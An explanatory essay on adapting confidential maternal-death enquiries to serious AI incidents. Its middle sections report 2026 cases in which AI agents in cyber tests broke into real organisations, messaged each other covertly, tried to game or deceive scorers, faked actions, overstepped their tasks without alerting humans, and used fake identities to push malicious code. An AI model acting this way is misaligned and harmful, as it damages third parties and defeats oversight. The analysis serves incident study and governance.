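# Confidential case review for rare AI failures, on the model of maternal death enquiries

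## What a confidential enquiry is, and what counts as a rare AI failure

A confidential enquiry is a systematic review of one defined kind of bad outcome. Experts from outside the organisations concerned read anonymised records of every case, or of a sample, and publish only the lessons they draw from the cases as a group. The best-known example, on maternal deaths, began in England and Wales in 1952. Since 2012 a collaboration led from the University of Oxford has run it for the whole United Kingdom under the name MBRRACE-UK (Mothers and Babies: Reducing Risk through Audits and Confidential Enquiries across the UK). Its reviewers try to find what might prevent future deaths, and do not assign blame.

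Serious AI failures pose a similar difficulty. They are rare compared with the small mistakes that AI systems make every day, and outsiders can seldom see the records that would explain them. Private companies hold most of the information about how these systems perform once in use, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Whether the obstetricians' method could work on such failures depends on its details, so it helps to follow one case through it.

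### From one death to a published report

When a woman dies of an infection soon after giving birth, nominated staff at her hospital are responsible for reporting her death to the MBRRACE-UK team in Oxford. The team collects reports of any death during pregnancy or in the year after it ends, whatever the place or circumstances. If the hospital forgets, the team may learn of the death from a coroner, a relative or a newspaper story. It also checks its list against national registers of births and deaths.

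The hospital then sends a full copy of her medical records. It comes with a form covering her health and care, and accounts from the doctors and midwives who looked after her, including anything they think should change (Nair, McClymont and colleagues, 2015, *When a mother dies*). The Oxford team removes the names of the woman, her family, the staff and the hospital before any reviewer opens the file.

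The reviewers, called assessors, are more than 100 senior clinicians who volunteer their time and work in other hospitals or regions. They establish the cause of death first, because they cannot judge the treatment of an infection, for example, until they know there was one. A pathologist, an obstetrician, a midwife and an anaesthetist each assess the case, and other specialists join them when their expertise is needed. According to MBRRACE-UK's *Maternal confidential enquiries*, the assessors compare the woman's care with national guidelines and choose one of three grades: good care, care that could have been better without changing the outcome, or care that could have been better and might have changed the outcome.

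The programme now has a few opinions about each death. A writing group from the relevant specialties takes the reviews of all the women in the UK and Ireland who died of the same cause over three years, checks the grades and looks for recurring patterns. The chapter on infection appears every third year, most recently in 2026. The recommendations go to bodies that can act on them, such as the medical royal colleges and NHS England.

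The 2026 report covered 252 women who died in 2022–24 during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end. One of its five national recommendations is for rapid access to antibiotics at the point of care, according to *UK maternal death rate 20% higher than in 2009–11* (NPEU, 2026), an announcement from the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit, the Oxford department that houses MBRRACE-UK. *Maternal deaths report highlights link between safe staffing and safe maternity care* (Burn, 2026) describes one of the cases, in which a woman died from infection at a hospital that readers cannot identify. The service was under pressure and had fewer midwives than recommended, and the assessors thought this could have changed the outcome.

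Confidentiality has limits. If an assessor sees signs of abuse, serious misconduct or a dangerously dysfunctional department, the programme can raise the concern with the hospital and the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership, which commissions the enquiry.

Counting deaths is a simpler job than reading cases, and MBRRACE-UK's *Maternal programme of work* treats the two as separate activities. The count produces the maternal mortality rate, which is the number of deaths during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end per 100,000 women giving birth, excluding coincidental deaths such as those from road accidents. A rising rate shows that something is wrong, and the enquiry then has to find the cause.

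### Seventy years of enquiries

When the enquiry began, new drugs against infection had helped to cut the maternal death rate to about a quarter of its level 15 years earlier, and the founders wanted to tackle the causes that remained, according to *Learning lessons in the UK* by Drife (2013), who spent 20 years as one of the programme's central assessors. In the original scheme, a national panel of obstetricians received detailed summaries of all maternal deaths, the Ministry of Health published their findings every three years, and officials then destroyed the papers on individual cases. The enquiry kept cases secret because staff who feared a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing would not give an honest account, according to *Saving mothers' lives*, a textbook chapter on the enquiries.

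Northern Ireland started a similar enquiry in 1956 and Scotland in 1965, and from 1985 a single enquiry covered the whole UK. It lapsed in 2011, which Drife blames on bureaucracy. MBRRACE-UK resumed the enquiry in 2012, reviewed the deaths missed since 2009, added cases from the Republic of Ireland, and has reported annually since 2014.

Other countries copied the model. *Implementation assessment in confidential enquiry programmes* (Jayakody and Knight, 2019) found 12 national systems and one for the Indian state of Kerala. Malaysia's system started in 1991, South Africa's in 1998 and Kenya's in 2017. *Introduction of confidential enquiry into maternal deaths in Ethiopia* (Girma, van den Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent regional version in 13 hospitals. The committee there reviewed 59 of 70 deaths, as the files on the other 11 held too little information to assess meaningfully.

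For AI, the method's spread to other outcomes matters more than its spread to other countries. Jayakody and Knight also found 19 confidential enquiries into matters other than maternal death, among them British programmes on suicide and homicide and on poor outcomes in medicine and surgery. So the method does not depend on anything peculiar to childbirth. But these are all health enquiries, whose assessors share a professional training and can compare a case with written guidelines. An AI enquiry would start with much less shared training and far fewer guidelines.

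### Why one hospital, or one company, learns little

The British maternal mortality rate for 2022–24 was 12.8 per 100,000. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 births a year would have a maternal death about every 19 months on average. If a particular cause accounts for a tenth of deaths, the hospital would have one from that cause about every 16 years, and a consultant might see two in a career. Nobody can identify a pattern from two cases so far apart. Even nationally, there are so few deaths that the Oxford team pools three years of data before looking for a trend, according to NPEU's *How are the MBRRACE-UK figures on maternal deaths in the UK calculated?* (2024).

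Drife's example of what pooling cases can reveal is ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb and can cause fatal internal bleeding. Over the years the assessors learned that the only symptom may be diarrhoea, which doctors had dismissed as a stomach bug in women who then died. Such a death would have looked like a freak event to the doctors in any one hospital. Drife adds that hospitals' own investigations rarely helped the national panel much, because a proper investigation requires experience of many similar deaths.

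*Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* (Cross-Sudworth, Knight and colleagues, 2019) examined 233 deaths in the UK and Ireland from 2012 to 2014. Hospitals had reviewed 76% of them. Of the 140 local reviews that the researchers could read, 12% had involved anyone from outside and 13% had worked systematically through the possible root causes, as national guidance required. The files may not have recorded everything the hospitals did, and the figures cannot show that the reviews were weak because maternal deaths are rare. Tight deadlines and the awkwardness of reviewing colleagues would produce the same result.

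An AI developer, which builds a model, may have millions of users and so might see the same failure many times. A deployer, which puts the model to use, may see it once, so a hospital that buys an AI tool is in roughly the same position as the maternity unit. But the developer's view is also partial, because the evidence is scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on top of the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. Competing developers also see little of each other's failures. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such failures, attributes companies' repeated mistakes to the lack of a collective memory.

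Unlike patients, AI models are also copied, and a fault in one model exists in every copy, so ten similar incidents in a week may be one failure or ten. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such incidents as an unsolved problem.

### Serious AI incidents and near misses

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm, either in real use or during a test in which it reaches real people or systems. The definition includes tests because several of the 2026 incidents began in them.

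*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a family doctor asks an AI model about a new patient whose bottle of methotrexate says "daily". Patients take methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, and taking it daily can kill. The model recommends a refill at the daily dose. If the doctor signed that prescription and the patient died, it would be a serious AI incident. The model would have "contributed to" the death but not caused it alone, since the bottle was already wrong and the doctor signed the prescription.

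Suppose instead that the pharmacist notices and rings the surgery. That is a near miss, an event that could have ended in grave harm but did not. Maternity care uses the term more narrowly, for a life-threatening complication that the woman survives, and Nair and colleagues estimate that there are about a hundred of these for every death. A woman who nearly bled to death has a detailed hospital record, but a prescription that a pharmacist corrected by telephone may leave none. Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether they include near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them.

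Most AI failures fall under neither heading. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has failed, but such errors are common enough to measure with ordinary statistics, and expert review of each one would be a waste. Case review is slow. In Ethiopia, the committee discussed each death for two hours on average, after members had read the file on their own. An enquiry can review every case this way when there are few, but MBRRACE-UK reviews a sample when there are many, as it does for women who survive. Whether an AI enquiry could review every case or would need to sample depends on how many serious incidents there are, and there is no reliable count without common rules for monitoring and reporting them.

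### Four other responses to disaster

A death in childbirth or an AI failure can also lead to a court case or an official investigation. A confidential enquiry runs alongside these and does not replace them.

| Response | What it is meant to settle | Does it name the organisation? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Who owes compensation, and how much | Usually | A judgment or a settlement, often private |
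| Regulator's investigation | Whether someone broke a rule | Usually | A penalty, an order or no action |
| Public inquiry | What went wrong in one disaster or institution, and who should answer for it | Yes | A long report, usually after public hearings |
| Accident board | What caused one accident | Yes | A report on that accident, with no finding of legal liability |
| Confidential enquiry | What might prevent more cases of the same kind | No | One report on many cases |

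The accident board is the closest equivalent to a confidential enquiry. America's National Transportation Safety Board and its French counterpart, the BEA, look for causes, leave liability to the courts, and are independent of both airlines and regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, treats that independence as essential because operators otherwise tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Accident boards do not offer anonymity. Everyone knows which airline lost the aircraft, so hiding its name would achieve little, and the public can later check whether that airline fixed the fault.

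A confidential enquiry gives up that check in return for candour. Marian Knight, who leads the maternal death enquiry, said when launching its 2026 report that the message applies across the whole country and singles out no maternity unit. This disadvantages bereaved families, because a report on pooled cases will not explain why a particular woman died. Nair and colleagues advise relatives to ask the hospital for its own review, but Cross-Sudworth and colleagues found no sign of such a review for roughly a quarter of the deaths they studied.

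### What others have proposed for AI

No one appears to have published a proposal for an AI version of the maternal death enquiry. Most of those who want to learn from AI failures have looked to aviation, particularly the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. The system collects confidential reports of safety incidents, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents modelled on this system, with elements borrowed from a public list of software vulnerabilities. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot finds the aviation system a sound comparison for the Linux Foundation's planned Shared AI Findings Exchange, which deals mainly with security incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers a wider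 range of fields, with nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

These are designs for reporting, and a voluntary reporting system receives only what people choose to send in. The maternal death enquiry instead tries to find every death, obtains the whole file and has several experts review it.

Mui and colleagues come nearer to that. Their model is the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons review their own department's deaths and complications without assigning blame. After an error or a near miss, a hospital would preserve the AI system's inputs, outputs and logs, have a mixed panel reconstruct what happened, and make a named person responsible for fixing the problem. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases in four ways each and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence, because both reviewers were co-authors of the paper and real cases will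 be messier. The main difference from a confidential enquiry is that the panel sits inside one institution. Sharing de-identified cases more widely is optional, and without it a hospital that met the methotrexate error once would have only that case to learn from.

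## How serious AI incidents were investigated in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models taking cybersecurity tests broke into, or tried to break into, the systems of real organisations unconnected to the tests. Three investigations of such incidents led to detailed public reports. The investigators read the models' records, ran experiments and looked for causes, which is much of what a confidential enquiry would do. Some investigators had far more freedom than others.

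The models were working as agents, each carrying out a long task on its own by running commands and using tools. An agent's actions are logged in a transcript, which usually includes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Investigators use transcripts much as maternal death assessors use medical records, though a single transcript can run to millions of words.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

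From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents on 13 July.

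At the end of the month OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published the report on 26 August. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

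The two organisations agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned messaging among agents in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and the company's plans to fix it. Under similar terms, a maternal death panel could describe the course of a haemorrhage without being allowed to ask whether the ward had enough midwives.

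Within those limits, access improved with each visit. The team started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit it had about 1,300, from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run new experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

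METR traced the attack to impossible exercises and the agents' mistaken beliefs about scoring. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents stuck with an impossible exercise looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 that joined at the busiest time, 97 had expressed an interest in it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had and received full marks. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. METR's search found none that tried to alert a human.

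OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, before these agents started, when traffic from earlier agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. Its security staff began investigating the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, paused some tests and wiped the messages that agents had left there. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again. An assessor would want to know whether a different response on 5 July could have prevented the attack, but METR's terms did not allow it to judge that.

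The team had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These copies made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the copies had misled it deliberately. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

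OpenAI could remove anything from the public report that was not already public, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred. In return, METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it stated that, apart from the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also acknowledged that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation has this problem, and an enquiry with a standing right to the records would have less of it.

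METR had earlier set out what a full investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet for incidents, and had found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three involved exercises run with Irregular, a company that builds security tests.

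The first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had left out, while gathering material for outside examination by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search's ascertainment, the share of true cases it found, was therefore three out of four.

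In each incident, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

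Anthropic's own staff investigated its incidents. Unlike METR at OpenAI, they had access to the models, the training records and tools for examining a model's internal activity, and they used these to overturn the company's first explanation. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as "closer to operational failures", in which Claude attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. By September the company thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, and that the models had acted recklessly on that conclusion. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

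One experiment that changed its view used the results Mythos 5 had seen during the incident. Staff showed them, one at a time and without the history, to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the signs could be recognised, and Mythos 5 had misread them in the middle of its task. Staff also reran the incident with added signs that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

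The research model stopped the attack partly by luck. When Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Someone with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. Biased reasoning had generally become less common in newer models, which the company tentatively attributes to changes in training. It also found that its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules.

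Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine its analysis, but the claims about training are based on records that only the company holds. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The terms are broader than OpenAI's were. They give METR an initial eight weeks and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and they allow staff to share confidential information.

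### The UK AI Security Institute's own test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 were by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

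In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported.

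The institute has no model to sell, which makes it more independent of Anthropic than Anthropic's own staff are. But it was investigating a test that it had designed. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and that it accepted these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The exercises were also misconfigured, so they had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reported that the testers had not thought a model with alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as people intend, clearly needed to be told to leave real people alone.

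Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), all from the institute, published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on 23 October, 12 weeks after the discovery. They had the full reasoning of every model they analysed, and they worked closely with Anthropic under terms that let a few researchers on each side read unredacted transcripts. They lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so they could suggest but not test an explanation based on training.

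During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers tested that explanation with a replay, rerunning the model through a reconstruction of the incident with one condition changed. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and produced the kind of summary that agents use to keep track of long tasks. To this summary they added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, the researchers asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

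After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 additions in place, it continued the attack in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake about the maintainer is therefore a poor explanation, because Mythos 5 could work out that the maintainer was real when asked, and knowing this did not change what it did.

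The result has some weaknesses. The replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right. The warnings appeared in a summary, but users normally put limits in the instructions. The researchers left out one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, because it recognised the simulation too often. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

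Anthropic's replay of its own incident gave a milder result, because Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. The two teams worked from different incidents and changed different things, so it is hard to tell whether their findings conflict. Maternal death assessors avoid some of this difficulty by using the same three grades for every case.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the British incident on the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reported that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

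The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not do so in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that awareness might partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in their comparison that never attacked. In a maternal death enquiry, a writing group would discuss such a disagreement before publication. Here the public has two reports, and METR, which is also receiving the transcripts, may publish a third.

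### When a chatbot user dies

When a death is linked to a chatbot, relatives are often the first to read the conversations, because the harm happens in private. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In their complaint, they quote the conversations and allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the exchanges or alerting anyone.

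On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An enquiry would look for this kind of general lesson, which emerged here because a death had become public. The two sides gave opposing accounts of the death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused it and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the conversations under seal, so the public could not check either side's excerpts against the full conversations.

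Many lawsuits end before a court decides what caused the harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, but in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle without a trial and did not disclose the terms. Governments have now taken legal action over the 2026 incidents too. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents and testimony from AI companies.

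A coroner's inquest is more like a confidential enquiry. In England and Wales the coroner establishes who died, when, where and how, and may not decide who is legally liable. The best-documented precedent involves social media rather than a chatbot. Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". According to Instagram's records, about 2,100 of the 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared in her last six months concerned suicide, self-harm or depression.

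The inquest established what she had seen, which her family could not have done alone, but it took almost five years. Walker then sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government and the companies. Recipients of these reports must reply within 56 days but need not do what the coroner suggests. Each inquest concerns a particular death, so somebody else has to collect the reports and look for patterns.

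### Looking across companies

Meta and Google have confirmed incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Within about three months, four leading developers had disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

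No organization appears to have reviewed the confidential records of several companies' incidents together. METR comes closest. It has investigated OpenAI's incident, has an agreement covering Anthropic's four, and has access to the UK institute's transcripts, but these are separate investigations on separate terms. The UK institute has run both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through simulated versions of its own incident, and Anthropic has recreated elements of other companies' incidents in its tests. This work shows how different models behave in the same situation, but it cannot show what a group of real incidents had in common.

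The public reports already suggest a pattern that pooling cases might reveal. Many of OpenAI's exercises were impossible, and the UK institute's had no apparent solution. Anthropic's description of the gap in its testing suggests that at least one of its exercises also couldn't be solved within the rules. Because three organisations made the same mistake, it looks more like a hazard in how the field builds its tests, whereas a tester who read only one report might take it for a local error. However, these are all cases that went wrong, and nobody has published a count of the impossible exercises that agents failed without incident.

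Governments have done little to ensure that outside experts review serious AI incidents. Some require developers to report these incidents to a regulator, but a report need not lead to such a review. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries learn from incidents.

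The existing routes fall short of a confidential enquiry in different places:

| Route | Independence | Completeness | Anonymity | Pooling of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Outside team, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could redact the report | Nearly all the relevant transcripts; nothing on training or safeguards | None for OpenAI or Hugging Face | One incident |
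| Anthropic's four incidents | Company staff, with an outside investigation to follow | All company records, but one incident still lacks a full study | Names the company and its models, but not the victims | Four incidents from one company |
| UK institute's test | The institute examined its own test; Anthropic made a separate assessment | Full transcripts; no detailed training records | Names the institute and the models, but not the maintainer | One incident, plus simulations with several companies' models |
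| Lawsuit or inquest | Independent judge or coroner | Whatever the parties disclose or the court orders | Usually none | Usually one death |
| Confidential enquiry | Assessors from other organisations | Every case or a sample, with the fullest file available | Hides the names of patients, staff and hospitals | Many cases from many organisations in one report |

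## Defining a case and finding every one

An enquiry needs a rule for what counts as a case and a way to find the cases that nobody reports. The maternal death enquiry has both. AI has several competing definitions of a case, some of them now law, but nothing like the registers that the enquiry uses to find unreported deaths.

### Which deaths count

The British definition of a maternal death follows the World Health Organization's, as Knight, Nair and colleagues (2016) explain in *Examining the impact of introducing ICD-MM on observed trends in maternal mortality*. It is a death during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end, from a cause that pregnancy brought on or made worse. This applies whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, a miscarriage or a termination, or was ectopic.

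A woman who bleeds to death after giving birth has died of a direct cause, meaning a complication of the pregnancy itself. If a woman had heart disease and pregnancy made it fatal, her death is indirect. The rate that newspapers quote excludes coincidental deaths and late deaths, which occur between six weeks and a year after pregnancy, so it does not count a woman who dies by suicide in the seventh week. Suicide was the leading cause of late deaths in 2022–24, and psychiatric causes accounted for a third of them, according to NPEU's *Maternal mortality 2022-2024* (2026).

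A pathologist and an epidemiologist, joined by an obstetrician or physician if needed, make these distinctions by deciding the cause of death from the anonymised records. Because the hospital does not decide, it cannot keep a death out of the figures by concluding that pregnancy had nothing to do with it.

### Checking the hospitals' reports

A hospital may not report a death because nobody there knew the woman had been pregnant. When the Oxford team checks its list against the national registers, it first asks the statistical offices for every death certificate that mentions pregnancy. That still misses a woman whose certificate gives only heart failure because the doctor who signed it did not know or did not record that she had a two-month-old baby.

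To find deaths that nobody has reported, the enquiry takes mothers' details from birth registrations and looks for the same women among the deaths registered over the following 12 months. When it finds one, it asks the hospitals where the birth and the death took place for the records. This works because the registers exist for other purposes and no hospital controls them. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a gap, because the UK has no national record of miscarriages to link in the same way. If a woman dies of an indirect cause soon after losing an early pregnancy, the enquiry may depend on the certifying doctor having noted the pregnancy.

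### From a count to a rate

The 2022–24 rate starts from 276 deaths. Removing 24 coincidental ones leaves 252, among 1,969,321 maternities:

252 ÷ 1,969,321 × 100,000 = 12.80 per 100,000

The maternal death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of maternities, meaning women giving birth at 24 weeks or later. The rate is imperfect because it includes deaths from ectopic pregnancy, but the count of maternities leaves out ectopic pregnancies that women survive. It is still good for comparisons because public bodies count births the same way every year.

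The 95% interval around 12.80 runs from 11.27 to 14.48, roughly the range of underlying risks that could plausibly have produced 252 deaths. A count of rare, independent events varies by about its square root, here 16. About twice that in either direction is 31 deaths, or 12%.

Comparing two periods is harder because chance affects both. With 250 deaths in each, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(250 + 250), or about 22, and chance alone will often produce a gap of up to 44 deaths, so a change smaller than roughly 17% cannot be distinguished from chance. Calculated as a ratio of rates, the threshold is a fall of 16% or a rise of 19%. Between 2019–21 and 2022–24 the rate rose by 10%, from 11.66 to 12.80, which NPEU could not distinguish from no change. The 20% rise since 2009–11 is just above the threshold.

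An AI enquiry would probably have far fewer cases. With 25 in each period and the same amount of use, only a fall of more than about 43%, or a rise of more than about 74%, would be distinguishable from chance. For its first few years, the enquiry could describe what went wrong but would be unlikely to show that failures were becoming less common.

### When definitions and reporting move the figure

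That 10% rise includes deaths from Covid-19, which were much more common in the earlier period. Either including or excluding them is defensible, but without them the rise is 24%, with an interval from 3% to 50%, and chance becomes a poor explanation.

Maternal suicide is another example. The British enquiry classed it as an indirect death until 2012, when new international guidance moved it to the direct group. When Knight and colleagues reclassified the deaths from 2003 to 2013, the direct rate rose by a median of 11%. For 2011–13 alone, direct deaths rose from 69 to 83, but the total stayed at 214 because the enquiry had already counted the suicides as indirect deaths. A region of Sri Lanka had classed suicides as coincidental and left them out. Under the new rules, its count of maternal deaths rose from 53 to 83, and 18 of the extra 30 were suicides.

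Better reporting can also raise the recorded death rate. In Namibia, fear of blame had discouraged health workers from reporting deaths, so in 2018 the national committee began visiting hospitals to explain that its reviews were anonymous. Heemelaar, Callard and colleagues (2023) found in *Confidential Enquiry into Maternal Deaths in Namibia, 2018–2019* that the reported ratio rose by 48%, from 62 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2012–15 to 92 in 2018–19. Reporting had clearly improved, as the committee obtained records for 69 of 70 deaths, compared with 80 of 119 before, and learned of eight deaths at home, when earlier reviews had recorded none.

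Reporting may not explain the whole 48% rise. Eleven of the 70 women died of hepatitis E, which had caused no deaths in the earlier reviews. Without those 11, the ratio would have risen 24%, to about 77, and with so few deaths, chance could produce a rise of that size. The committee had also missed some deaths. The World Health Organization estimated Namibia's true ratio at 215 in 2020, and later hospital visits turned up more unreported deaths. Hospitals were supposed to report a death only after finishing their own review, and overworked staff often never finished. The committee responded with a short form, due within 24 hours, that staff could submit with hardly any details.

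Anyone starting an AI enquiry should expect the count to rise at first, and should warn ministers and journalists before it does.

### What the law requires AI companies to report

Three laws now define a reportable AI incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of systems the law classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful general models, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three definitions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains a separate European duty, in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk".

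| Law | What a company must report | To whom, and by when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some systems. 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules do not yet |
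| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the largest general-purpose models | AI Office, "without undue delay" | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
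| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | The state, 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both the European and the New York rules changed during 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept Article 73's starting date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 seems to apply to almost nothing. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The law also sends some reports to the AI Office instead of national regulators, mainly where one company makes both the system and its underlying model.

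An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's definition.

### What each law leaves out

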